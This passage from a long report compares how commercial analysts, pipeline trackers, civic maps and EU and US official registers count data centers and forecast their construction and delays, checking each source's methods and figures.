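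For the 2024 version of its model, SemiAnalysis analyzed over 3,500 data centers individually in North America, but for the rest of the world it relied on regional totals from another firm, Structure Research, and followed only selected clusters itself. The current model lists cities and major buildings in several other countries, including China, Malaysia and India.

### Promised and delivered megawatts

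In August 2026, SemiAnalysis advertised a quarterly score for every hyperscaler and neocloud, comparing the megawatts each company had promised with those it delivered. By November, the product page no longer mentioned the score. SemiAnalysis instead emphasized that it sets its own date for each site and writes a note when this differs from the operator's plan. Both the score and the notes require records of what each company promised and what it built.

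The scores themselves are only for clients, but a campus in New Jersey illustrates how one might work. The developer DataOne is building it for the neocloud Nebius. Knuhtsen and colleagues published the original schedule and their estimates of what followed:

| Deadline | Promised by then | Delivered by then |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 25 MW | 0 MW |
| September 2025 | 50 MW | 0 MW |
| December 2025 | 100 MW | About 25 MW |

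The figures for delivered capacity are based largely on cooling equipment. Images showed enough chillers for 25 MW going onto the roof in September, and the next set was not in place on December 15. The site had therefore delivered about a quarter of what its developer had promised by the end of the year. SemiAnalysis estimates that the first 50 MW were complete in January or February 2026, after 10 or 11 months, and considers this very fast by industry standards, so a low score can reflect an ambitious promise more than slow construction.

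The score also depends on which promised delivery date is used. In June 2025, the first delivery moved from July to August, so the site would not have missed a July deadline under the new schedule. SemiAnalysis doesn't explain publicly whether it scores companies against their first schedule or their latest one.

### Firms that ask operators and firms that observe sites

SemiAnalysis gets most of its evidence from documents and images, which it can collect without the operator's help. 451 Research, part of S&P Global, relies more on direct contact. S&P Global describes its data as primary research from site visits, briefings and surveys. 451 Research's database covers hyperscale, leased, colocation, wholesale and cryptocurrency-mining data centers, according to S&P Global's *451 Research Data Center Knowledge Base*. It also gives quarterly estimates of each site's capacity use and revenue,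 which satellite images can't show. S&P Global has given the number of facilities as 12,960, 13,000 and, most recently, 14,500.

DC Byte's analysts also speak daily with operators, suppliers, advisors and investors, according to its *News and Articles*, and its researchers live in the regions they cover, according to its *A Global Team*. The firm's profile on a marketplace for data vendors, Neudata's *DC Byte*, adds "on-the-ground verification" and a total of 400,000 MW tracked. That is 400 GW, while Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the world's data centers at about 50 GW through 2024. Most of DC Byte's total must therefore be unbuilt capacity. This is consistent with DC Byte's *The World's Most Comprehensive Data Center Map*, which includes land-banked sites, meaning land that a developer holds for possible future use.

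Asking operators can produce better information than observing their sites, but only if the operators answer honestly. An operator may not want to admit that a building is half empty, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent it from naming the tenant. Firms that observe sites don't need anyone's permission, but they have to infer what is inside the building. The two methods overlap, since SemiAnalysis visits sites and DC Byte checks what it hears.

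Aterio is a Canadian firm that covers the United States. In *Amazon's $12B Louisiana Data Center Push and Nuclear-Powered Texas Campuses* (2026), it says it updates its dataset daily and tracks every active, under-construction and announced project in the country. In March 2026 it used a satellite image to confirm that crews were clearing land for a 2 GW campus near Fort Stockton, Texas. Aterio's *About our Data Centers Dataset* describes power estimates for over 1,000 buildings, including some that are only announced.

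Analysys Mason's *Data centre database* (Langham and Sherrington, 2026) relies on public sources, such as planning websites, regulators, companies and local newspapers. It covers the largest owners and hyperscalers in North America, plus major projects announced in the last 12 months, so it could miss an older project by a smaller developer. It lists a site's power, cooling and cost only where these are public, so secretive projects are likely to have blank fields.

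Synergy Research Group bases its hyperscale figures on the data centers of 21 large cloud and internet firms, according to its *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026). In 2025 it also filtered out smaller "points of presence", according to Data Centre Solutions' *Hyperscale data centre count hits 1136*. For colocation, it follows more than 320 companies, and for firms that run their own servers, it uses hardware sales data. Synergy's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) gives a worldwide pipeline of almost 1,500 large data centers. A month later, Synergy published a pipeline of 915, which is smaller because it covers only hyperscale data centers.

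Two other firms have narrower aims. TeleGeography's *Data Center Research Service* maps nearly 5,000 active colocation sites and lists each site's connected networks and rental prices. It helps companies decide where to rent space, so an AI campus used only by its owner would be outside its main subject. The Uptime Institute, a data center advisory firm, counts only campuses of more than 100 MW that developers have publicly announced since early 2021, and has found over 350.

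Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that developers will build half of these campuses and that half of those built will reach their planned power. It concludes that 25% of all the planned power will be used. But this calculation omits the power used by campuses that open at less than their planned size. If the campuses are similar in size, Uptime's assumptions imply a share somewhat above 25%.

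### What clients get and what the public gets

Clients mainly pay to learn which tenant uses each building and to get long-range forecasts. Epoch AI doesn't name a user for every site and looks only two or three years ahead. SemiAnalysis identifies the customer behind each hyperscaler's megawatts and provides a forecast to 2032. Its clients also get calls with the analysts and notes on individual sites.

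A recent example is SpaceX, which expects to add about 13 GW of data center capacity in 2027. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) told all readers that 3.6 GW was under construction and that SemiAnalysis had identified more than 9 GW in total. Subscribers to the model had already received several notes showing the sites. Without those notes, a reader can't tell which sites make up the 9 GW, or how many of them SemiAnalysis only suspects belong to SpaceX.

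Most prices are available only on request. An exception is Analysys Mason's file *National data centre development pipelines 2Q 2026* (Attwood, 2026), which costs $2,199 and covers 95 countries outside the Americas. Attwood states that the figures describe announced projects and are not forecasts.

Most of the firms also publish some findings free, often to advertise the paid data:

| Firm | What it releases free |
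|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | The opening parts of some articles, with industry or company totals and selected sites |
| S&P Global | US and state totals for power demand, in news articles |
| DC Byte | A map account with limited features |
| Synergy Research Group | Rankings of markets, growth rates and pipeline counts |
| Aterio | Monthly updates on US projects |
| Uptime Institute | The number of large projects and the share it expects developers to build |

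Free totals need the same care as paid ones. Aterio (2026) counted 169.65 GW of US capacity announced in 2025, while Synergy Research Group's firm pipeline for the country is around 45 GW of IT power. Aterio's total includes projects that will never be built, and Synergy leaves out what it calls "longer-term plans".

### Whether to trust a closed model

The best reason to trust these firms is that some of their customers can check some of the data themselves. A hyperscaler that buys the SemiAnalysis model knows the power and opening date of every site it runs, so it can quickly tell whether the entries for those sites are right. A firm that kept making large mistakes about its clients' own sites would probably lose those clients. Investors discover errors more slowly, but they can lose money on a bad forecast.

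SemiAnalysis has also reported delays early. Core Scientific told investors that it would deliver 250 MW to the neocloud CoreWeave by the end of 2025, but an October 29 image showed several buildings without chillers at its campus in Denton, Texas. SemiAnalysis warned its clients of a delay before CoreWeave's next earnings report, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues.

SemiAnalysis chose which successes to publicize, and some are less impressive than they sound. In June 2026, it claimed to have "successfully predicted" that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of the year. With six months of the year left, the prediction had matched only CoreWeave's own guidance. SemiAnalysis also reported that its end-of-2026 forecast for the data centers that hyperscalers build themselves in North America had changed by only about 1% in six months, but this stability doesn't show that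 the forecast is accurate.

Outsiders can't easily settle the question because they can't inspect the method. SemiAnalysis writes of its data-gathering techniques that "the full stack is not disclosed publicly." Its product page gives no error range, whereas Epoch AI provides one for its IT power estimates. The Federation of American Scientists found no public baseline assessment of how well satellite images work for tracking data centers.

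A public dispute in October 2026 shows how much of SemiAnalysis's forecast outsiders can check. The investor Brad Gerstner said on a podcast that the firm's forecast of 43 GW of new capacity in 2027 was too aggressive and guessed about 25 GW. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues replied with pictures of 40 campuses, totaling more than 24 GW, that they expect to open in 2027. Most already had their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment in place. If these campuses open on time, Gerstner's guess will almost certainly be too low, because these sites alone would nearly reach it. But by then SemiAnalysis was forecasting 50 GW, and the other half of that capacity depends on hundreds of sites that only clients can look up.

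The customers who can check the numbers may also have an interest in them. Hyperscalers buy the SemiAnalysis model partly to study their competitors, but it covers their own sites too. A company that finds an error about its own site might correct it, or might prefer that competitors keep believing it. A research firm might also hesitate to publish something that embarrasses a large client. DC Byte has similar incentives because it sells to hyperscalers and operators, and it also depends on the industry for information. These incentives don't show that any firm has changed an entry to please a client. SemiAnalysis has publicly disputed Oracle's schedule for the New Mexico campus, which shows that it is willing to contradict a large company.

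Some of 451 Research's forecasting record is public. In June 2025 it predicted that US data centers would need 58 GW of grid power by the end of the year, and it later estimated that they had used 64.4 GW, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026). It also raised its 2030 forecast by 56%, from 117.1 to 183.2 GW, in less than a year. 451 Research produced both the 2025 forecast and the estimate used to check it, so an error in how it counts sites could affect both.

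A few outsiders can examine the underlying data. Princeton University has the 451 Research database from 2014 onward, and Bordelon (2026) says people there may use it for academic research but not for commercial or investment purposes. They could compare its entries with permits or satellite images. Testing old forecasts would be harder because S&P Global labels the dataset as not "point in time", which normally means that revised values replace the earlier ones.

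Paid data can also come with public definitions. Wood Mackenzie publishes the meaning of every field in its US dataset, as described by Scollard. For example, when a developer gives only a year for a project's opening, the dataset records December of that year, so an entry of December 2027 may mean that the developer said only "2027". The definitions don't explain how Wood Mackenzie checks the power figure for a particular site, so a buyer would still have to ask.

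## Trackers of planned and unfinished projects

Pipeline trackers may list a data center years before any chips arrive. Epoch AI estimates the chips at the sites it covers, but outsiders can rarely do this before construction starts, so pipeline trackers usually report power capacity in megawatts instead. They show where new construction and electricity demand are likely to appear. But anyone can announce a gigawatt project, so compilers have to decide which announcements to believe.

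### Cleanview: from permits to building records

Cleanview's first list had more than 500 planned US data centers and took three people most of a summer to compile. They went through hundreds of state and county environmental files, including Virginia's air permits for data centers, Texas's permits for large sources of air pollution and California counties' archives of environmental reviews. Some files, like the 312-page Texas file on Stargate, were under an unfamiliar name, so they had to work out whose project each one was.

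Cleanview often found more projects by following up on a permit. One project in an environmental file might lead to another 20 on the developer's website, because some developers advertise their sites to attract a tenant. Securities filings and investor presentations added the size and timing of each phase, as with Applied Digital's Polaris Forge 1 campus in North Dakota. After each discovery, the team also searched local news for other projects in the same city and county. In New Albany, Ohio, such a search turned up a local list of all planned projects.

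Searching outward from known projects works well in places with many data centers, but it's more likely to miss a private developer's only project in a county where nobody has built a data center before. Developers' websites may list projects that never go ahead, since a company advertising for a tenant may not find one.

Cleanview's current tracker also covers sites under construction and in operation. It splits each campus into buildings and records the location, facility power, IT power, status, tenant and utility. Users can therefore count the four buildings under construction at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin without treating the whole campus as unfinished. The tracker lists 4,649 data centers on 1,567 campuses. Each project has a page with its sources and satellite images, so clients can check the entry.

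Capacity totals depend heavily on which project stages are counted. *Bypassing the Grid*, by Cleanview founder Thomas, covers 59 US data centers that plan to build their own power plants, with about 90 GW of generating capacity in total. It found that only 2.2% of this capacity was operating in mid-2026 and another 1.2% was under construction. About 36% had permits, and the remaining 60% consisted of announcements and early plans. The total is therefore 90 GW if every project is counted, but about 3 GW if only capacity operating or under construction is counted.

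Thomas expects between 5 and 13 GW of this capacity to be operating by the end of 2027. It would reach 13 GW if every project with a signed tenant kept to its schedule, which would add 10 GW in 2027 alone. Only about 1 GW was under construction in mid-2026, so almost all of that 10 GW would have to come from power plants that nobody had started building.

Cleanview also checks developers' claims about their progress. Fermi America's website describes its Project Matador in Texas as under construction. According to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, satellite images have shown no noticeable activity there for months, because Fermi has no tenant and can't raise money without one.

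### SynMax and IIR Energy: dating construction from images

SynMax, a satellite analytics firm, forecasts when data centers will open by looking for evidence of construction in satellite images. It works from a list of projects kept by its partner IIR Energy, an industry research group that tracks what companies have promised to build. SynMax's *Stop guessing, start knowing* (2025) describes adding projects from IIR's database so that the firm could check their opening dates against the images.

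SynMax records when crews clear the land, when the first structures go up and when construction finishes. According to its article *How accurate is our data center forecasting*, SynMax uses these milestones to estimate an earliest, a median and a latest opening date, based on the fastest, average and slowest past projects. *Expanding Our Data Center Coverage* (2025), also from SynMax, includes two examples.

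| | Google, West Memphis, Arkansas | EdgeConneX, New Albany, Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capacity | 360 MW in five units | 120 MW |
| Land cleared | July 6, 2025 | July 23, 2025 |
| Listed opening date | February 26, 2027 (first unit) | March 31, 2026 |
| SynMax's earliest date | June 25, 2026 | July 12, 2026 |
| SynMax's latest date | September 7, 2028 | September 24, 2028 |

Google's date falls within SynMax's range, so it looks achievable. EdgeConneX's date is before SynMax's earliest date for it, so the project would have to be built faster than almost anything SynMax had observed.

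Both ranges begin exactly 354 days after land clearing and end 1,159 days after it, even though one campus is three times the size of the other. SynMax can narrow the estimate once structures appear. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* gives three buildings median dates exactly 413 days after their first structures. At least in these examples, SynMax seems to forecast by adding a fixed waiting time to the date of a milestone. This method is easy to reproduce, but it doesn't allow for experienced builders working faster or large buildings taking longer.

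SynMax has since added a weekly score that can distinguish such projects, rating each site 0 for no progress, 1 for limited progress or 2 for significant progress. SynMax's *The WPI Online Date Is Live* introduced a forecast of each site's probability-weighted opening date based on this weekly progress.

A finished building may still lack power or chips. SynMax flies drones with thermal cameras over some sites to look for heat, and has changed the status of projects where the readings didn't match its records. It flies one or two missions a week, or at most about 100 a year. SynMax watches more than 2,600 projects, according to its *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress*, so most entries depend on satellite images alone.

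Land clearing is a sign that a developer is willing to spend money, but it doesn't guarantee a data center. According to SynMax's *Vulcan providing critical equity insights for data center development* (2025), Fermi cleared land for Project Matador in October 2025, and then work stalled. SynMax read the late clearing as a warning that Fermi would miss its schedule. It also suspects that some developers use 2027 as a placeholder for projects with no realistic opening date.

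### Sightline Climate and the Uptime Institute: large announced projects

Sightline Climate, an energy research firm now called Currence, tracks data centers worldwide that are above 50 MW and were announced in 2024 or later. It uses AI to collect news and filings, which its analysts interpret. Clients can see each project's score on the firm's "Readiness Curve", which measures how close the project is to being built.

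The Uptime Institute's threshold of 100 MW is higher, but its data go back further, to 2021. It compares each project's progress with the original proposal. Its older proposals are the most informative because their developers have had time to act. Uptime Institute reported the status of the 250 proposals from 2021 to 2024 in January 2026:

| Status | Share of proposals |
|---|---|
| First phases operating | 12% |
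| In planning or development, nothing operating yet | 37% |
| Uncertain, delayed or stalled | 48% |
| Canceled | 3% |

Only about 30 of these campuses had opened any part of their site. The first two rows add up to 49%, close to Uptime's general expectation that developers will build half of giant projects. But some projects in development will probably fail, and some stalled ones may restart.

The 3% figure for cancellations is low partly because failed projects often end without an announcement. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe developers withdrawing a proposal before a formal vote so that opponents elsewhere can't point to a public rejection. A project may therefore have been abandoned without being formally canceled, which makes Uptime's category for stalled projects useful.

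### Projects filed in several places

Developers often announce several projects at once to find out which can get permits and power fastest, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026). If they intend to build only one, a tracker that lists them all will overstate future capacity. When a developer abandons one county and files a modified design in another, a tracker will also count the same project twice until its staff notice.

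Requests for grid connections can far exceed real demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that in April 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, over 87% of it for data centers. Texas's record demand is about 85 GW. SemiAnalysis classed 311 GW of the requested power as "phantom" demand from data centers it doesn't expect to materialize. Speculative filings slowed after a Texas law required developers to document their control of the site and pay at least $100,000 for a study.

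Suppose a developer files for a 500 MW campus in three counties and will build only one. Each tracker would probably treat the filings differently:

| Tracker | How it handles uncertain projects | Likely result for the three filings |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanview | Labels each project's status and tenant | Three entries, 1,500 MW announced or permitted |
| SynMax | Bases its dates on construction milestones | No milestone-based date until crews clear a site |
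| Sightline Climate | Excludes small sites, scores readiness and checks for construction | 1,500 MW announced, none under construction |
| Uptime Institute | Excludes small sites and expects 25% of planned power to be used | 1,500 MW proposed, 375 MW expected |

None of these methods identifies the three filings as alternatives. A tenant's name could connect them, but developers often file before they have a tenant, or keep the name secret. Counting only sites under construction removes most duplicates but also excludes many real projects that haven't started.

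Uptime's percentage works best for large totals, where errors in both directions can cancel out. A utility can't use it to determine which of the three counties will need 500 MW. Individual projects can also differ greatly from the average. Uptime's list of the largest proposals includes Fermi's campus at 11 GW and Data City, near Laredo, Texas, at 5 GW, which together make up about 9% of all the power proposed in 2025. Knuhtsen and colleagues found no physical progress at Data City and no news since its announcement, so its chance of being built is probably much less than 50%.

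### Sightline Climate's finding for 2026

On February 24, *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) reported that roughly 140 of the 777 projects in Sightline Climate's database had opening dates in 2026, with a combined capacity of at least 16 GW. About 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW had no visible construction progress, although data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build. Sightline predicted that 30 to 50% of the 16 GW would be late.

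Sightline based this range partly on 2025, when 26% of expected capacity slipped and another 10% of projects pushed back their dates. But Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) and Latitude Media report the 26% as a share of 110 projects, not of capacity. The share of projects and the share of capacity can differ considerably if large projects are more likely to be late.

Sightline's prediction is more optimistic than the 11 GW figure suggests. If 50% of the 16 GW opened on time, that would be 8 GW, and if 70% did, it would be 11.2 GW. Even if all 5 GW under construction opened in 2026, another 3 to 6.2 GW would have to come from sites with no visible construction in February. Those sites would have to be built in about ten months, when construction normally takes 12 to 18. Either the forecast was generous, or more construction was underway than Sightline's data showed.

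Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that much more was underway, counting over 5 GW under construction at sites that just two hyperscalers were building for themselves. This is a serious objection if SemiAnalysis counted only sites due in 2026, as Sightline did for its 5 GW figure, but otherwise the two numbers aren't comparable.

They also criticize Sightline for following well-publicized projects, including many from inexperienced developers who were never likely to meet their dates. Sightline's rules support this criticism, because they exclude projects announced before 2024, some of which had a long head start and were more likely to open in 2026. In June 2025, Sightline listed just over 8.9 GW due by the end of 2026. Eight months later, it listed at least 16 GW due in 2026 alone. Some of the additions may have been older projects that Sightline had only just found, but any new ones would have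 needed to start construction almost immediately.

SemiAnalysis and Sightline agree that many announced projects won't open in 2026. Sightline counts a project as delayed if it misses the developer's date, while SemiAnalysis had never accepted many of those dates. Some news reports misstated the findings. TechSpot (2026), for example, applied the worldwide figures to the United States and described the projects as "delayed or canceled", though Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations.

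### The Financial Times finding

On April 17, 2026, the Financial Times reported that nearly 40% of US data center projects due that year were at risk of opening more than three months late. It also reported that over 60% of projects due in 2027 had not begun construction, according to Delfineo's summary, *US data-centre delays threaten to choke AI expansion* (2026). SynMax estimated likely completion dates by measuring progress in satellite images and comparing it with IIR Energy's benchmarks, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*.

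The 40% is a share of projects, not megawatts, so it doesn't show how much capacity would be late. It also depends on what counts as a project. SynMax gives separate dates to buildings on the same campus, so a large campus could count several times.

The article's main example was an Oracle campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas. In early April, crews had cleared land for six of its ten planned buildings, but construction was visible on only one. SynMax thought that building could be ready in December at the earliest, while comparable projects suggested late 2027. At another OpenAI site, in Milam County, Texas, only one building was under construction.

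OpenAI and Oracle rejected these conclusions and told the Financial Times that their projects were on schedule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026). The developer SB Energy said the same about Milam County. The companies could be right about their current schedules even if SynMax is right that the sites are behind their original ones. SynMax now records both the original and current target dates because developers often change their targets without announcing it.

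SynMax's data also show projects running early. One building, listed as CMH-02-2, went from land clearing to its first structure in about a month. SynMax's median date for it was May 11, 2027, more than seven months before the company's own date.

### What later 2026 data show

Later evidence supports the view that many projects would miss their 2026 dates, but it doesn't confirm either percentage. Sightline's forecast covers capacity due by December 31. The Financial Times used a margin of three months, so a project due at the end of December could open in March 2027 without counting as late.

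Some apparent updates contain no new data. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported Sightline's finding under the company's new name, Currence. The article repeats the February figures of 777 projects, 16 GW and 5 GW, so it can't show whether they had changed after five more months of construction.

SynMax's later *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) is more informative. It compared construction in June with the dates that companies had given investors or that IIR had recorded. Several projects were ahead of public expectations for the next few quarters, but developers had moved about 4.5 GW to late 2027. Those new dates may also be too early. Half of the projects originally due in the last quarter of 2025 had cleared land by June 2024, about 18 months ahead, but many of those due in the last quarter of 2027 had not cleared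 land at the same point.

Another analysis, SynMax's *Data center construction trends*, covers every project that developers had once scheduled for 2026. Of nearly 600 projects with over 30 GW, SynMax considered about 200 projects with 10 GW likely to open that year. This two-thirds shortfall is larger than either headline finding, mainly because SynMax started from the earliest announcements, while the Financial Times and Sightline looked at projects that still had 2026 dates after the year had begun.

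Whether the Abilene campus is late depends on which schedule is used. In April the Financial Times described it as the only OpenAI site in Texas that was on track. Building permits had put the completion of its third and fourth buildings in March, but they still weren't online in June, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026). Oracle had delivered six buildings by September, so the third and fourth were months late by the permits' schedule.

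Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reported in September that Goldman Sachs expected only 50 to 60% of planned data center capacity to come online. This is in line with the earlier forecasts, but it can't confirm them because it is also a forecast.

SemiAnalysis's steady forecast for 2026 doesn't refute them either. The firm had already put most early-stage projects in 2028 or later, so a developer could miss a 2026 date without changing the forecast.

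## Free maps, directories and official registers

Trackers that focus on large new projects leave out most of the smaller data centers that have been running for years. Directories and public maps include many of these, and official reporting schemes are meant to cover every data center above a fairly small size. These sources can help readers find out what is at a particular address, who operates it and how it affects the surrounding area. They contain little about AI because most don't distinguish a building full of GPUs from one full of ordinary web servers.

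### Directories that operators and volunteers fill in

Data Center Map has collected listings since 2007. Its *About our Data* explains that operators use the site as a marketing tool and can add or change their own listings. Users send in tips, while staff look for missing operators and review differences from other databases that software finds. The directory mainly covers companies that offer colocation or cloud services. It also includes some hyperscalers and cryptocurrency miners, but fewer of the data centers that businesses and governments run for themselves. The minimum size is 10 cabinets (the enclosures that hold servers), so a single room can qualify.

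Nearly all of the 13,525 listings have coordinates, but most have no figure for power:

| Field | Listings with a value | Share of all listings |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 12,634 | 93% |
| Power in MW | 5,010 | 37% |
| Floor space for servers | 4,691 | 35% |
| Year operational | 3,721 | 28% |
| Total building size | 2,777 | 21% |
| PUE | 962 | 7% |

Operators don't have to tell Data Center Map how much power a site has, so a figure appears only if they supply it or somebody finds it elsewhere. An operator with space to lease has a reason to advertise its capacity, but a hyperscaler that fills its own building doesn't. Adding up the listed megawatts would therefore miss a lot of capacity. Dividing the sum by 37%, the share of listings with a figure, wouldn't fix this, because the sites without one may be larger or smaller than the rest.

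None of these fields describes the chips. A colocation company can advertise a 50 MW building without mentioning that its tenant has filled it with GPUs. Sorting the directory by power would produce a list of candidates, but some would run ordinary cloud services.

The number of listings also overstates the number of sites. A campus with four data centers has five listings, one for the campus and one for each data center. Under the counting rules that Data Center Map adopted at the end of 2025, such a campus counts as one "unique location" and four "unique facilities". If the number of buildings is unclear, the whole campus counts as one facility, so the facility total can rise when staff learn more about an old site.

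Data Center Map warns that its project stages are only indicative, because it is hard to track when they change. This uncertainty affects Pew Research Center's count of US data centers in development, which relied on those stages and included "land banked" locations with no known construction plans.

OpenStreetMap is a free world map that volunteers edit. They draw the outline of a data center from aerial images or local knowledge and tag it, usually as "telecom=data_center". They can add the operator's name, but no tag is required, and an outline doesn't show a building's power supply or chips. A windowless building that nobody recognizes as a data center stays on the map as an ordinary building.

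The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's Open Source Data Center Atlas takes US data centers from OpenStreetMap and gives their locations, operators and footprints. It therefore has the same gaps as OpenStreetMap, and finding a site in both sources isn't independent confirmation. Although a US government laboratory publishes the atlas, it isn't an official register, and nobody has to report to it. Other free maps also reuse OpenStreetMap. Gigawatt Map, for example, uses it to locate buildings where telecom networks connect to each other.

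### Maps of local effects and opposition

In 2026 a university and several civic groups published maps of US data centers. These maps add information about water, land, politics and protest, which developers rarely put in their announcements.

*New U.S. Data Center Ecosystem Tracker Brings AI Infrastructure Into View* (Cole, 2026) describes the US Data Center Ecosystem Tracker, which the University of Virginia's National Security Institute launched in October. The first of its three dashboards shows individual facilities, with map themes for status, capacity, power, water, policy and opposition. The second divides the country into 50 km hexagons and can display two measures together, so users can compare regions. The third does the same for Virginia's 133 counties and independent cities. The institute is interested in competition with China and wants to compare the two countries' capabilities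 later.

Cole doesn't state the tracker's criteria for including facilities or explain where the facility data come from, so users should be careful with the regional totals. A hexagon with little recorded capacity may contain few data centers, or many whose capacity nobody has published.

More Than Just Parks, a website about public lands, has a clearer rule for its *Data Center Tracker*. The tracker includes any US facility or project that its compilers can connect to a public record, defined broadly to include industry news, other trackers and company announcements as well as local planning and utility filings. Readers can suggest sites, but the compilers look for a record before adding them. The map shows 2,182 data centers, with 909 operating, 429 under construction and 844 proposed. It also gives each site's distance from the boundary of the nearest protected land, and 341 sites are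 within 10 miles of a park, forest, refuge or wilderness area.

A separate list covers 572 stopped projects, which developers canceled or withdrew, officials voted down, or a moratorium paused. Sightline Climate, which tracks only projects above 50 MW, had recorded nine cancellations, so the list probably includes many local defeats that pipeline trackers miss or classify differently. Stopped projects make up 31% of all projects that are stopped, proposed or under construction. This isn't a failure rate, because it excludes projects that have already opened, a moratorium may end, and a developer may try again in another county.

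More Than Just Parks presents 512 campuses "at the scale of a power plant" as the AI buildout. Size is a reasonable clue that a campus is for AI, since few other uses need so much electricity in one place. However, size doesn't show that a site has AI chips, or that a proposed campus will ever get them.

Another map, Powered By Who, had over 2,100 US sites in July, from proposals to operating data centers, according to *Who's Building That Data Center?* (Bartz, 2026). The map marks contested projects and lets readers compare clusters of sites with a region's power generation and politics. Bartz doesn't mention a minimum size or the map's sources.

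Powered By Who and More Than Just Parks have similar totals but seem to include quite different sites. Bartz found that three states account for roughly 70% of the projects on Powered By Who. The three largest states in the More Than Just Parks tracker, Texas, Virginia and Georgia, account for only 35% of its sites.

Civitar, a for-profit company with a free map, lists 1,541 active data centers and 297 proposed ones. It has 632 more active sites than More Than Just Parks, but only about a third as many proposed ones. For each site, Civitar uses AI to write a briefing on water, noise, air and five other subjects from nine public data sources. Its software rejects any briefing that contains an unsourced number. The citations make the briefings easy to check, but the sources mostly describe the land and people around a site, not the equipment inside it.

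The environmental campaigner Erin Brockovich opened a map in April that collects information from the public, and she has received thousands of tips, according to DW. Residents may notice surveyors or a zoning notice before a project appears in a tracker. But tips are probably most common where people are already worried about a project, so an empty area on such a map is weak evidence that nobody plans to build there.

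### Official reporting in Europe and the United States

The European Union already collects data from individual operators, while the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) plans to start a national survey in 2027.

| | EU database | Proposed US survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Operators of data centers in the EU, except sites that serve only defense and civil protection | Data centers across the country, though it is unclear whether they will have to |
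| Minimum size | 500 kW of installed IT power | 1 MW of IT design capacity |
| Timing | Every year, starting in 2024 | Every year from 2027, covering the year before |
| What the public sees of one site | Nothing from the database yet; a sustainability label from 2027 | Nothing |

Operators' first reports to the EU were due on September 15, 2024, and later ones are due each May, according to the industry association EUDCA. Schmidt and Joyner (2026) found in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* that only 36% of eligible data centers, around 770, had reported. This implies that more than 1,300 of about 2,100 eligible sites had not. The European Commission considers only 80% of the data it has received accurate and reliable.

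Under the 2024 regulation that set up the database, the European Commission publishes the data in aggregated form, and the Commission and national governments must keep all information about individual data centers confidential. However, the directive behind the scheme requires governments to make data centers publish information about their energy performance, as the law firm Philip Lee notes. EUDCA adds that what becomes public about a facility depends on how each country puts the directive into national law. For a particular European site, the operator's website is therefore worth checking as well as the official statistics.

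The EU may soon publish a little more. According to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026), the Commission proposed a rating scheme for individual data centers on September 21, 2026, and the European Parliament and the Council had two months to examine it before it could enter into force. According to the law firm Linklaters, under the July draft the database would issue the first public labels by August 15, 2027. The labels would grade each site from A to G on PUE and on water use, and show its energy sources and whether it is ready to reuse waste heat. Both grades are based on ratios, so a 1 MW site and a 1 GW site can get the same grades.

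The Commission is also consulting on minimum performance standards until December 14, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

The United States began with pilots in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies operating data centers in these places and asked each to report on at least one, so companies could leave out the rest. In its April letter to Senator Warren, EIA said it would run a second round in at least three more states before developing a mandatory survey.

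Senator Warren's office (2026) presented this plan as a victory in *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers*. But the notice EIA published in November doesn't state whether the annual survey will be mandatory, according to Voltgrid News. EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year, each taking an average of 8.7 hours to prepare. It will publish only aggregate statistics, as a federal confidentiality law requires.

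The US government is also trying to get data from the utilities that supply data centers. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes two such measures. Congress passed a bill on December 1 that requires EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its regular electricity industry survey. Federal energy regulators have also approved a proposal for utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to a register of large loads. That threshold would exclude most ordinary data centers but include nearly every site that Epoch AI tracks.

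### Why registers don't replace estimates of AI capacity

Even a complete register of electricity use would not show how much of the electricity AI consumes, and companies rarely publish that figure. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of 13 major AI data center operators in which only Google had published the electricity use of its AI hardware. He wants Congress to make AI data centers report training and inference separately, but neither the EU labels nor the US notice requires this.

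Even at a site known to contain only AI chips, power use alone isn't enough to determine computing capacity. A megawatt at Stargate Abilene provides over 1.5 times as much computing capacity as a megawatt at Amazon's New Carlisle campus, so an estimate also requires knowing which chips are installed.

Annual surveys are also slow for an industry that adds hundreds of megawatts at a time. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 rose by 300 MW in November 2026. The US survey would not record the electricity this new capacity used in 2026 until after collection begins in 2027, and would then combine it with every other site's. Official sources can also miss planned data centers. The March draft of the EU rating scheme would allow operators to report a site before it opened, but would not require them to.

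Official data will be more useful for checking totals and covering the many sites below 100 MW that Epoch AI mostly leaves out. For example, analysts could learn from a national metered total that their estimate of average utilization is wrong, but not which sites caused the error.

### The argument over disclosure

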